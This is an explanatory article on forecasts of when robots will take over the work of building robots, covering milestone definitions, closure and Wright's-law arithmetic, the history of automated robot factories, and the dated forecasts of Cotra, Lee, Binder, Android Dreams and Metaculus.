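# When robots will build robots: the forecasts, and how fast the production loop would run

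## What it means for robots to build robots

Robots have helped make other robots since at least 1981, but people still do most of the assembly, make most of the precision parts and build the factories. The robot production loop is the feedback that would follow if robots took over that work. More robots would make new robots faster, and the new robots would speed up production again. Published forecasts of when this will happen range from the early 2030s to around 2040, and some observers expect it to take several decades longer.

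The date when robots start building robots matters because robots can't be copied like software. Once a company has trained a capable AI system, it can run millions of copies at once. But a company that had perfected a humanoid, a robot of roughly human shape, would still need years to produce its first few million, according to *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Forethought's rough research note on self-copying factories. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) puts the world's output in 2025 at roughly 16,000 humanoids and 570,000 robotic arms, while billions of people do physical work. If software good enough to run a humanoid in any manual job appeared tomorrow, it would have very few bodies to run, and how fast AI reached physical work would depend on how fast factories could build more. Denain and Rivière mostly leave robots building robots out of their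 estimates because they expect it to start only once many capable robots are at work. After that, they expect it to shorten the timeline.

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that cheaper machines add little to output once there is nobody left to run them, and factories can't make workers. Robots that build robots would remove this limit. Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for what might follow, in which physical production grows ever faster because automated factories build more and better automated factories. It expects that a country with a lead in AI and robotics could quickly turn a fast explosion into a decisive military and economic advantage, and that the extra energy and computing power would feed back into AI.

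### A ladder of five milestones

"Robots building robots" can describe a cart that delivers gearboxes to a workbench or an economy that runs without people. The five rungs below divide that range from easiest to hardest.

1. Carrying. Robots move parts around a robot factory while people do the making. A wheeled robot that takes a box of motors from the storeroom to a worker's bench is enough.
2. Assembly. Robots do most of the final assembly, from parts that arrive finished. In a plant that the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc opened in April 1998, a two-armed robot puts together smaller robots, with a vision sensor and six force sensors to correct for parts that lie slightly out of place, as Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, report.
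3. Parts. Robots also make the components, above all the actuators, the units that move a robot's joints. An actuator consists of a motor, sensors, electronics and a reducer, the precision gearbox that turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong motion. Pieces of this rung have existed for decades: Fanuc claimed that a robot paired with a lathe could turn out 320 robot-related parts an hour with nobody attending.
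4. Factories. Robots put up the buildings, install and calibrate the production lines, and repair them. Denain and Rivière reckon that it takes 2,000 people to build one Tesla Gigafactory, and at this rung robots would do those people's jobs.
5. Self-sufficient AI. No human labour remains anywhere. The term comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, means by it a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots that sustain them, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human being suddenly died. Robots would mine the quartz for the chips, make the silicon wafers, etch them, and build the data centres and the power stations.

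The upper rungs do not require any single robot to copy itself. Forethought thinks it more plausible that machines in many factories would reproduce collectively, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

Cotra's rung also depends on whether firms use the technology. If AI systems could run a power station's repair crew of robots, but people still did the repairs, the rung would not be reached, because the robots would not be there on the day the people vanished. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defends this as an advantage of the definition, since she expects companies to automate their own supply chain within a couple of years of being able to. She also expects a period in which a few people still do odd jobs and nobody can tell how hard those people would be to replace.

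### Closure, onset and doubling time

Closure is the share of the work of making a robot, from mining to final assembly, that robots and other machines do without people. Because it counts work, it is a stricter measure than some older definitions of self-replication. Freitas and Merkle are willing to call a factory self-replicating if it contains every tool needed to make another such factory, even if people operate all the tools, but that factory would have low closure.

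Suppose, using invented figures, that each robot takes 100 hours of human labour, with 10 spent on final assembly and 90 on castings, gears, motors, wiring, electronics and raw materials. If robots take over all of final assembly, each new robot still needs 90 hours of human labour. The same workforce can then make 100/90 times as many robots, a one-time increase of about 11%.

More generally, if people did all the work to begin with, and closure then rises to *c*, a workforce of fixed size can make 1/(1 − *c*) times as many robots:

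| Closure | Robots from the same human workforce |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times as many |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few percent of the work. Automating the first half doubles output, while going from 95% to 99% multiplies it by five. Binder applies the same arithmetic to the whole economy: if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. The formula assumes that labour is the only limit and that people can move freely to whatever work remains. The second assumption is optimistic, since a worker who used to bolt arms onto torsos cannot immediately start grinding precision gears.

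*Android Dreams* (2025), a scenario of how robots might spread through the economy by 2045, gives figures for estimating how much labour goes into a robot's parts. It puts actuators at 30 to 50% of a robot's cost and human labour at around 60% of actuator manufacturing. If that 60% is a share of cost, labour in the actuators alone accounts for 18 to 30% of the robot's cost. These are one scenario's round numbers, but they are consistent with the example.

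Onset is the date at which robots do enough of the work of making robots to noticeably raise the growth rate of robot production. High closure does not guarantee onset, because a shortage of some part, or of buyers, can limit production even if each robot takes very little labour to make. A factory can also reach the assembly rung without onset, so a news report that robots now assemble robots is poor evidence that the loop has begun. Fanuc's robots were assembling robots in 1998, yet on Denain and Rivière's figures the yearly production of robotic arms now doubles only about every eight years. One company's plant proves little about a future with far more capable machines, though, and weak demand may explain the slow growth better than scarce labour does.

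A doubling time can refer to the number of robots in the world or to the number that factories make in a year, and the two can differ enormously. If a factory makes 1,000 robots every year and none of them wears out, its yearly production never doubles, but the stock grows from 1,000 to 2,000 in one year, to 4,000 in another two and to 8,000 in another four. Forethought gives six years for the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots. Denain and Rivière give doubling times for yearly production, based on the trend from 2022 to 2025, of about eight years for robot arms, ten months for four-legged robots and six months for humanoids. They distrust the humanoid figure because production started from almost nothing and most buyers so far want the machines for research or marketing.

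### Wright's law

Many of the forecasts also rely on a regularity about cost. Wright's law holds that the unit cost of a product falls by a roughly fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, that is, of all the units that anyone has ever made. That percentage is the learning rate, and the formula is

cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^*n*

With a learning rate of 20%, a product that costs $100 at the start costs $80 after cumulative production doubles once, $64 after two doublings and about $51 after three. After ten doublings it costs a little under $11, but cumulative production has grown 1,024-fold. Each doubling requires as many new units as were made in the product's entire history before it. The formula does not include time, so to predict the price in a given year, a forecaster must also estimate how quickly cumulative production will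 double.

Learning rates differ a good deal between industries. Forethought collects published estimates of how many doublings of production it takes to halve a cost: between one and ten in chemicals, between one and two and a half in hardware, and about three for the economy as a whole. The formula converts these to learning rates of 7 to 50% in chemicals, 24 to 50% in hardware, and 21% for the whole economy. A forecaster who uses the highest rate in one of these ranges will predict a much lower price after ten doublings than one who uses the lowest.

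### From von Neumann to the Autofac

The mathematician John von Neumann treated the self-reproducing machine as a problem in pure mathematics, using a model made of abstract computing cells. Konrad Zuse, who built the first programmable digital computer in 1941, approached it as an engineer. In remarks that Freitas and Merkle reprint, he describes a tool factory that could make its own essential parts and complains that the idea met with complete opposition. Von Neumann also showed how to calculate the maximum growth rate of an economy that makes all its own inputs. Binder now applies this method to automated industry.

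Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry funded a study of "unmanned manufacturing" between 1973 and 1976. In the proposed plant, a crew of ten would replace about 750 workers and make some 2,000 different parts. The plant was also meant to reproduce itself. A seven-year, 12-billion-yen national research programme followed. Part of the attraction was a price loop in which robots built by robots should be cheaper, cheaper robots would be put to more uses, and wider use would pay for further automation. In 1980 NASA studied a self-replicating factory for the Moon.

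In January 1981, Fanuc opened a $38 million plant near Lake Yamanaka where industrial robots made other industrial robots, with nobody in attendance for one or two shifts out of three. The company expected about $70 million of output in the first year with 100 supervisory staff, and $300 million within five years with 200. The plant proved uneconomic, and Fanuc eventually shut it down. Its 1998 plant was the second attempt. In 2004, Freitas and Merkle found that "appropriate automation" was still more cost-effective than total automation, and that jobs such as routing wire harnesses and fitting sensors were largely manual.

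People now discuss two routes to robots that build robots. One is a compact workshop that copies itself. The best worked-out example is a proposed machine called the Autofac, named after the self-reproducing factories in a science-fiction story. It is a metal shed one metre on each side, weighing about 50 kilograms, filled with small robot arms and machine tools and run by an AI system in a distant data centre. It would take in steel castings, electronics and other parts at one end and build a second Autofac at the other. Its designer starts from an estimate that a machinist would need a year to build a new machine shop. Tools a fifth of the normal size would work five times as fast, running without sleep would cut the time by another factor of four, and clumsiness would double it. That gives 1 × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks per copy. Ten rounds of copying, a little under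 a year, would turn one Autofac into about a thousand.

By weight, 92% of the Autofac's input is steel and 6% is lubricant and cutting fluid. People elsewhere have to supply the remaining 2%, about a kilogram for each machine, which includes the electronics, copper wire and grinding wheels. Engineers who have argued over the design object that most of the difficulty lies in this kilogram. A billion Autofacs would need a billion of these packs, including processors and camera sensors that no machine shop can make. Nobody has shown that an Autofac would be profitable, and the engineers object to the economics as well. They argue that manufacturers switched to plastics and carbide cutting tools because these were cheaper, so a machine that uses steel for nearly everything gives up efficiency to be simple enough to copy. One of the engineers had worked for a company whose machining cells often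 ran unattended for six hours or more, but which still could not do without people after more than a decade of trying.

The other route keeps the existing industrial economy and puts general-purpose robots into its factories, where they take over from the workers one job at a time. The robots can use the machine tools and supply chains already in place, so nobody has to reproduce all of industry in one small building. Forethought expects many of the early robots to be humanoids, because engineers designed most equipment for human operators, and expects other shapes to replace them as factories change. Binder sees less need for hands, noting that a tool can go straight onto the end of a robot arm. Most of the forecasts below concern this second route.

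### The dates on offer

Knowing when to expect one milestone is little help in predicting another. A forecaster could consistently expect robots to do most final assembly by 2030 and self-sufficient AI to arrive in the 2070s. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient, but both expect weaker milestones to arrive earlier. Lee thinks an AI system could in theory run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace those people.

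Expecting a higher rung by a given year generally means expecting the lower rungs by then too. Anyone who gives self-sufficient AI better than even odds by 2036, as Cotra does, must give robot-made actuators at least the same odds by that year. The exception is her suggestion that AI might become self-sufficient through tiny, partly biological machines, which would bypass the ladder. Doubt about a higher rung doesn't imply doubt about the lower ones, so Lee can give self-sufficient AI low odds and still expect robot-made actuators quite soon.

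The forecasts also differ in kind. Cotra and Lee give probabilities. *Android Dreams* presents a dated scenario in which robots become able to do all the tasks of making robots during an era labelled 2027 to 2032, several years before growth takes off. The forecasting site Metaculus pools the guesses of 19 people on *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, a task near the assembly rung, though the product is a computer. Binder makes the timing depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, and does not claim to know when that will come. Forethought and Denain and Rivière discuss the loop without giving a year when it would start.

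Two of the entries are more than twenty years old. In 1995 Raj Reddy, who headed the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, listed "95% self-replicating systems" among the things that would be within technological reach in twenty years. That deadline passed in 2015, and people still build the factories. His colleague Hans Moravec gave a date of 2040, which is at the late end of the range in *Android Dreams*.

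| Who | Date of forecast | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy, according to Freitas and Merkle | 1995 | Closest to factories: "95% self-replicating systems" within technological reach | By 2015 |
| Moravec, according to Freitas and Merkle | 2004 or earlier | Factories: robots able to design and build automated factories that make improved versions of themselves | By 2040 |
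| *Android Dreams* | November 2025 | Onset of the loop | About 2035 to 2040 |
| Cotra | January 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Possible by about 2031; more likely than not by early 2036 |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% by about 2046; median about 2076; 10 to 20% never |
| Metaculus, 19 forecasters | June 2026 | Close to assembly: robots on the market build a personal computer on their own | 13 August 2030 |
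| Binder | August 2026 | Factories and all the industry that supplies them | Follows AGI, which might arrive in "2030 or 2050" |

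## The case for the early to mid-2030s

The case for an onset in the early to mid-2030s starts from AI software and treats the robots as something that will follow. It comes down to a sum:

onset = date when AI can do most remote work + lag before AI runs robots at scale

Remote work means any job a person could do from home on a computer. Once AI can do most remote work, factories still have to build the robots, companies have to install them, and the AI has to learn the particular jobs. The lag is the time all this takes. If AI could do most remote work by 2031 and the lag were three years, onset would fall in 2034.

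Binder argues that robots would start building robots soon after AGI arrives, and Cotra supplies dates. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could accept Binder's whole argument and still expect this to start in the 2050s. A date in the early to mid-2030s therefore also depends on a forecast that AGI will arrive early, which Binder's argument doesn't provide.

### From remote work to robot control

Binder first argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Remote jobs as different as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning, predicting how objects will behave, real-time control and learning on the job, so a system with all those skills would need only a robot to control.

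He points to progress at two levels of control. At the upper level, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, work out what a machine should do next. They already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. At the lower level, developers train AI on recordings of people operating machines by remote control, so that it learns the fine movements people make without thinking. These systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

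Binder also thinks the hardware has been good enough for decades. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for more than half a century, but they could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense. Machines could do skilled work when a person did the thinking. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and others have built structures under water and performed surgery by remote control. Binder also points out that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers on a cable and no sense of touch.

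These examples show that a competent mind can do skilled work through limited hardware, but they are weaker evidence about speed and cost. Binder himself notes that remote control was worth the trouble only when a person couldn't be there, which suggests that working by hand was usually quicker or cheaper. He expects AGI to have ample patience, which would help if robots were plentiful. But robots would be scarce early in the loop, and it would take three of them working at a third of human speed to do the work of one at full human speed.

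The forecast also depends a good deal on what counts as remote work. Someone could steer a robot arm from home over a video link. If the definition includes that job, AI that can do remote work can also control robots, but the AI date comes later because AI must first be able to steer them well. If the definition excludes it, the AI date comes sooner, but Binder's step must also cover robot control. Combining an early date from forecasts about office work with a short lag based on the broader definition leaves the difficult part of robotics out of both.

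### Brains, bodies and money

Cotra makes a similar argument about humanoids. In her conversation with Lee, she says that companies already make them by the thousands or tens of thousands. She leans towards thinking that bad brains, rather than bad bodies, keep them from being more useful, as she thinks was the case with self-driving cars. She notes that Lee, too, had written that he wouldn't be surprised to see the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. His main objections concern hands, durability and the cost of repairs.

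If Cotra is right about brains, better software would make existing designs useful, and the number of bodies would matter more than their quality. She thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of them. She also asks Lee to imagine production that doubles every year. Starting from the roughly 16,000 humanoids that Denain and Rivière count for 2025, factories would have made about 2 million in total by the end of 2031 and about 33 million by the end of 2035. If most of those machines still worked, there would be enough for the civilisation she describes, even without robots building robots. But production may not keep doubling for ten years.

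Binder also argues that robots could pay for themselves quickly. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour would save its purchase price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. He thinks that price is reachable because a humanoid uses much the same parts as a car: metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. The Chinese maker Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid, the G1, for around $13,500. The six-week estimate leaves out electricity, computing and repairs, and assumes the robot works at human speed. At half that speed, with the robot idle half the time, payback would take about 24 weeks, which most factory owners would still accept. But the robot has to last that long, and Lee gives the example of one that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor.

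Cotra expects the incentive to automate to be strongest in chip production. AI companies are already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of their advanced chips, and she doesn't think it is expanding fast enough to meet the demand she foresees. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, added that attempts to make more chips in the United States run into a shortage of trained workers. Robots that could do those workers' jobs would let chipmakers open more plants, which is worth far more than the saved wages. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but he doubted that a lack of workers for routine physical tasks was holding chipmakers back, since machines probably do most of those tasks already. He suggested that what's scarce might be knowledge that Taiwanese engineers have never written down. Cotra replied that companies would train AI on that knowledge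 because it would be profitable, and that more capable AI could also learn unfamiliar jobs from textbooks and by trial and error.

The same incentive should apply to robot factories once robots are in demand. Binder expects investors to pour money into robotics after AGI arrives, outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers. The incentive is weaker for the thousands of suppliers further up the chain, a problem Collier raised. Few companies would pay to train an AI system on how one small grease factory works. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will cover these jobs all at once. She compares them with language models, which learned to code, converse, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of tasks.

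Even on this view, robots would not take over the physical work immediately. Binder thinks it plausible that factories would employ more people while the investment boom lasted. Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start after AI has begun to speed up its own development, and to move more slowly at first. In the explosion's first stage, AI directs human workers and makes them more productive. Robot production could therefore accelerate for a while with people still doing the physical work. That would look like onset in the production figures, even though robots would not be causing the acceleration.

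### Cotra's dates

Cotra published her forecast of self-sufficient AI in Planned Obsolescence on 5 January 2026. She repeated it to Lee, saying that self-sufficient AI was "more likely than not within 10 years" and could very well happen sooner. She thinks that if a plague wiped out humanity in the first quarter of 2036, the AI systems and their machines could probably keep running and growing for centuries.

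Self-sufficiency is a much stricter milestone than onset. At 90% closure, the same human workforce can make ten times as many robots, so the growth rate should rise well before people are no longer needed. So if robots are self-sufficient by early 2036, onset has to come earlier, though Cotra doesn't say by how much.

Her 50% includes the route through tiny, partly biological machines, and she finds it hard to put a very low upper limit on that route's probability. The chance that ordinary robots reach self-sufficiency by 2036 must therefore be somewhat lower than 50%. The chance of onset by then could still be higher, because onset is much easier to reach.

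A later post in Planned Obsolescence breaks the path into steps. For any sector of the economy, Cotra asks how much output would fall if all the people stopped working. Today the answer is 100% everywhere, since tractors don't farm by themselves. She then defines three thresholds:

- Adequacy: machines can just about keep producing without people, however badly.
- Parity: removing the AI would hurt output more than removing the people.
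- Supremacy: removing the people would raise output, because working with them costs more than they contribute.

She applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, the makers of chipmaking equipment, power plants and everything else AI runs on. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, if it hasn't already, and parity a couple of years after that. Companies would then have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands, and supremacy would follow within another year. The resulting AI systems could probably learn new skills, including controlling robots and doing the work of mines and chip factories, from far less data than today's systems need.

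Her medians are early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. They appear in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post about software engineering (SWE) and AI timelines from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The post's own medians are early 2031 and late 2034. Its second milestone also includes the ability to win wars and requires fully autonomous manufacturing, though it allows a brief period for converting existing robots and factories.

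Mid-2032 is surprisingly early compared with the January forecast. A sector that would stop without people can hardly have reached parity, so by mid-2032 AI production should be able to continue without them, which is most of what self-sufficiency means. "More likely than not within ten years" is consistent with a median of 2032, but Cotra's remark to Lee that hers is a "10-year 50% forecast" is harder to reconcile with that date. Part of the difference may be that a self-sufficient population must sustain itself indefinitely, finding new materials and power sources as old ones run out. The production milestone is more useful for estimating onset, and it supports a date around the start of the 2030s.

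The last step of Cotra's argument is the weakest. Once AI research has run its course, Cotra writes, automated production would mainly require "rolling out AI to enough places and manufacturing enough actuators". But making enough actuators is a large part of what the robot production loop is supposed to solve. If their supply grows slowly, AI could be ready to run the machines years before there are enough of them.

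She does give reasons to expect a short rollout. Regulators pay less attention to the machinery behind AI than to consumer products, and the companies involved adopt new technology quickly. If a supplier moved too slowly, an AI company could buy it or take over its work. Earlier generations of AI would also have automated much of the chain already, so the newest one could fit into existing routines. These reasons apply well to chip design but less well to precision reducers, because an AI company that buys a reducer maker still has to wait for the grinding machines.

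### Earlier milestones

Forecasts about simpler robot tasks offer a partial check because their dates arrive sooner. The Metaculus estimate for when robots will be able to build a personal computer on their own is August 2030. Two of the factors listed with that estimate favour an earlier date. Computer parts are standardised, which makes it easier for a robot to transfer its skill from one computer to another, and Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind released new robot AI models in April 2026. The list also includes a difficulty that could delay the date, which is that the robot must handle several parts at once with millimetre-scale precision.

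Building a computer resembles the final assembly of a robot in some ways, since both involve screws, cables and connectors that break if pushed too hard. But a robot is heavier, has moving joints and needs calibration afterwards. The question is also about what robots will be able to do, and a robot that could build a computer in six hours would show the ability even though no manufacturer would buy it for that purpose. The estimate also comes from only 19 people.

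Nvidia has already demonstrated part of the job. Mein-MMO's *Nvidia "takes" a hobby from PC gamers* describes a robot that mounts a graphics card on a motherboard, with code anyone can download to set up their own robot arm. Three readers of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals AI robots that taught themselves to install GPUs into motherboards* raised objections that bear on the words "on their own". One noted that the card was tiny, another asked whether the robot could plug in the power cable, and a third wondered who had put the parts on the table.

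Other Metaculus forecasts, from October 2025, put the first reliable general household robot in August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038, and a machine that can match a kindergartner at building with Lego in March 2027. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot...* concerns a robot that learns new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. The forecast probability of such a robot rose from about 42% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. Since Unitree's G1 already costs less than that, the rise probably has more to do with learning than with price.

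Robot makers are unreliable sources on timing, because they sell the machines and raise money on their prospects. Tesla reportedly aims to sell its humanoid, Optimus, for $20,000, but outside forecasters have been cautious about when it will be available in large numbers. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Tesla an 18% chance of being able to mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027, and expected them to go on sale to American consumers in May 2029. A delay of a year or two at one company would weaken the case for the mid-2030s only slightly. The case would weaken more if several makers were shipping large numbers of robots and customers still found no use for them.

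Robots also start from a low level. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026) found that autonomous robots already deliver food, move goods through warehouses and inspect remote infrastructure with high reliability, but most of the industrial and household tasks it assessed had not reached commercial use. For the production loop to start around 2033, robots would have to be doing much of the work in their own supply chain within about seven years. Cotra and Binder think that is possible because they expect AI to improve far more over those years than one would expect from robotics alone.

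### How far the sum moves

Some of the best evidence for rapid improvement comes from software. Redwood Research describes AI agents that completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work on large programming projects, with a few hours of human guidance at most. This works best when the AI can easily check its own results. It writes tests, runs them, fixes what fails and repeats, so a bad decision along the way rarely ruins the project. AI judgment in less clear-cut cases has improved more slowly.

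Physical work offers fewer easy checks of that kind. A finished computer is easier to check than most products because it either starts or it doesn't, but a robot that bends a connector can't restore the previous version. Simulation helps to the extent that simulated parts behave like real ones. Progress in programming is therefore good evidence for the first term of the sum and weaker evidence that the second will be small.

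The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group also forecasts "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and so is a closer match to remote work than the automated coder is. Redwood Research's median for top-expert-dominating AI is the second half of 2034, about three and a half years after its median for parity in AI research.

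The table below adds lags of two and five years to each of four starting dates. The two-year lag is Cotra's "couple of years", and the five-year lag leaves more time to build the first robots in quantity. The starting date in Cotra's row is her median for parity in AI research plus the year she allows for supremacy.

| AI milestone | Date | Onset after 2 years | Onset after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
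| Kokotajlo: automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2033 |
| Cotra: supremacy in AI research | About early 2031 | Early 2033 | Early 2036 |
| Redwood Research: top-expert-dominating AI | Second half of 2034 | Second half of 2036 | Second half of 2039 |
| Binder's later example for AGI | 2050 | 2052 | 2055 |

The date of onset depends much more on the choice of AI forecast, which moves it by more than 20 years, than on the choice of lag, which moves it by three. Binder similarly calls a few years of diffusion a rounding error compared with the uncertainty about AGI. For onset by the end of 2035, AI has to be ready by the end of 2033 with the shorter lag, or by the end of 2030 with the longer one.

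The rows describe different achievements. An automated coder can't do most remote work, so the first row is too early unless AI can do the remaining jobs very soon afterwards. The third may be too late, because installing a gearbox doesn't require AI that matches the world's best lawyers. Redwood Research expects autonomous manufacturing at about the same time as top-expert-dominating AI, in late 2034. Those figures put onset in the mid-2030s, since robots should do enough of the work to raise the growth rate before they can do all of it.

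Adding the median wait for AI to the median lag also generally gives too early a date, because both could turn out much longer than expected but neither can be less than zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI is equally likely to arrive in 2, 4 or 12 years, and that the lag is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 6 years. The medians, 4 and 2, add up to 6. If the wait and the lag are independent, the nine equally likely totals are 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 13, 14 and 18 years, with a median of 8. Counting from 2026, adding the medians gives 2032, two years before the actual median of 2034.

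The error shrinks if a short wait tends to go with a short lag. If the shortest wait always came with the shortest lag, and so on up, the only totals would be 3, 6 and 18, and the median would again be 6. Redwood Research thinks waits and lags are correlated in this way for AI milestones, because if AI arrives early, it will probably also advance quickly afterwards. The correlation may be weaker for robots, because a factory for reducers takes time to build however soon the AI arrives.

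The first term is also unstable. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians each moved by about a year and a half in the three months before their update, and the onset dates that depend on them would have moved as far. The AI Futures Project reported only slightly shorter timelines in its next update. Cotra has named several things that would change her mind about the robot route. She would like to see graphs of how robot hands are improving and how many humanoids factories make. She would move her dates back if general-purpose robot AI stopped progressing altogether. Above all, she wants someone to map the whole chain of AI production and count the people it still depends on, which she guesses is tens of millions today.

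## The case for 2035 to 2040

A forecaster can expect human-level AI soon and still put onset in the late 2030s by allowing a longer lag before robots speed up their own production. *Android Dreams*, published on 13 November 2025 by a robotics engineer who had worked on Tesla's Optimus and at the robotics company Dyna, sets out such a forecast in detail. In its scenario, AI for computer work reaches human level in 2029, about as early as in the forecasts that favour the early 2030s, but the robot production loop doesn't start until about 2035 to 2040. That is a lag of 6 to 11 years, compared with the roughly two years that Cotra's reasoning suggests.

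Much of the difference comes from dating onset later than the point when robots can do every task in making robots, which falls between 2027 and 2032 in the scenario.

### From sorting packages to making robots

The scenario follows invented companies, each standing for a type of real one, through three overlapping stages.

| Years | Robots | How they learn | Work they take over |
|---|---|---|---|
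| 2026 to 2030 | Cheap Chinese machines with grippers | People steer them by remote control or wear recording frames | Sorting packages, folding laundry, simple food processing |
| 2027 to 2032 | Humanoids | From video of people at work, then by practice | Manufacturing and farming, including all the tasks of making robots |
| 2031 to 2045 | General-purpose humanoids | From video of every kind, then on the job | Construction, mining, services and finally homes |

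A shortage of data drives the stages. Language models could learn from internet text, but no comparable record exists of how to move a robot's joints. According to the scenario, the largest collection of robot movements is less than 0.01% of the size of a leading language model's training data, and each stage uses a cheaper way to get around the shortage.

Training by remote control, the method of the first stage, works for jobs that hardly vary. A company puts its robots into a package-sorting centre once they reach 80% of human performance and charges for them by the hour. As they gain experience, they reach 95% of human speed. By 2030 the company has more than 100,000 robots at work. But every new job takes months of data collection and installation, and at that pace general ability would take more than ten years and cost tens of billions of dollars.

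Video is much cheaper to collect. In the scenario, a remote-control rig costs $40,000 and an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that records a worker's movements, costs $5,000. Filming a worker takes two to four cameras at $75 each, so for the price of one rig a company could film at least 130 people doing their normal jobs. Robots with simple grippers learn poorly from these recordings because their hands are too different from human hands. This is the main reason the scenario gives for humanoids winning. The robots then practise in world models, AI-generated simulations that respond to what the robot does, until they work faster than people.

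Even then, a humanoid needs video of each job before it can start. In the third stage, developers work out how to train robots on video in general, and a robot arriving at a new site can do most jobs about as well as an average person. In the announcement of the essay, which Gold reproduces in *Research Notes*, the author dates this step to 2031 and predicts that robots will outnumber people by 2045.

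### Why the loop would start years later

The central claim is that the self-reinforcing loop is 10 to 15 years away, which means late 2035 to late 2040 if counted from November 2025. Robots become able to do the necessary tasks sometime between 2027 and 2032, so the loop could start anywhere from three to 13 years after that. The claim appears in the chapter on 2027 to 2032, so a reader could also count from a date inside the story. That would put the start as late as 2047, which is too late if robots are to outnumber people by 2045. The scenario also has China's loop starting earlier than America's, by an unspecified margin, so the global start might come near the beginning of the range.

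The scenario names four things that hold the loop back after robots can do the work:

- Organisation. Companies have to reassign people, sign contracts and fit robots into routines that differ from site to site.
- Factory design. Engineers laid out existing plants around human workers and their shifts.
- Conventional machinery. Robots don't replace the lathes, presses and grinders, so more robots need more of these machines too.
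- Raw materials and their processing. The scenario gives this the most weight, because both human labour and refining capacity limit the supply.

The last cause is the order in which robots enter industries. They enter manufacturing and farming first because these are simpler, while people keep doing the mining and construction until general-purpose robots arrive. So for some years robots can do every job inside a robot factory, but people still dig the ore and put up the buildings. If mines and refineries can't expand, robots on the assembly line will save wages without producing many more robots.

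Some evidence from outside the scenario supports the first two causes. Ani Kelkar, a McKinsey partner interviewed in the firm's *The age of thinking machines*, says that in large projects companies spent five dollars on safety systems and infrastructure for every dollar spent on a robot. He adds that AI and easier programming are now changing the ratio. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, observes that even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, although an extra copy costs nothing to make. Robots have to spread through factories too, and they also need factories to make them.

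A simpler cause of delay, which the scenario leaves out, is that the first capable robots would be too few to matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that robot factories and their suppliers employ a million people in 2030, and that 10,000 robots work beside them, each doing half as much as a person. The robots then add 0.5% to the workforce. If the number of robots working in the supply chain doubles every year, they add 10% after a little over four years and do as much work as the people after nearly eight. Onset would fall between about 2034 and 2038 even if mines and managers caused no delay. Starting with 100,000 robots would make both dates more than three years earlier, so the delay depends heavily on how many robots companies have already built for other purposes.

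### Labour in the actuators

In the scenario, the US government tries to start the loop by subsidising one part of the supply chain, actuators. The scenario's figures have actuators making up 30 to 50% of a robot's cost, and labour making up 60% of the cost of the actuators. Automating that labour could therefore cut the cost of a robot by at most 18 to 30%, and only if the robots doing the work cost nothing.

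The figures are best read as an engineer's rough estimate. The main text of the scenario ties neither of them to a particular robot, factory or year, and both would vary considerably. Labour's share will be far higher in a workshop that assembles a few hundred actuators by hand than in a plant that makes a million, and higher in Ohio than in Shenzhen. It is also unclear what the 60% refers to. If it refers to the price of a finished actuator, the calculation above holds. If it refers only to the actuator factory's own processing costs, then the magnets, bearings and steel it buys are extra, and labour is a smaller part of the total.

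The table shows how much this matters. The second and third rows use invented figures. Both assume that robots do the work for a quarter of what people cost, and the third also assumes that purchased materials and parts make up half the cost of an actuator.

| Assumption | Saving if actuators are 30% of the robot's cost | Saving if they are 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is 60% of the actuator's cost, and robot labour is free | 18% | 30% |
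| The same, but robot labour costs a quarter as much as human labour | 13.5% | 22.5% |
| As above, but labour is 60% of processing costs only | About 7% | About 11% |

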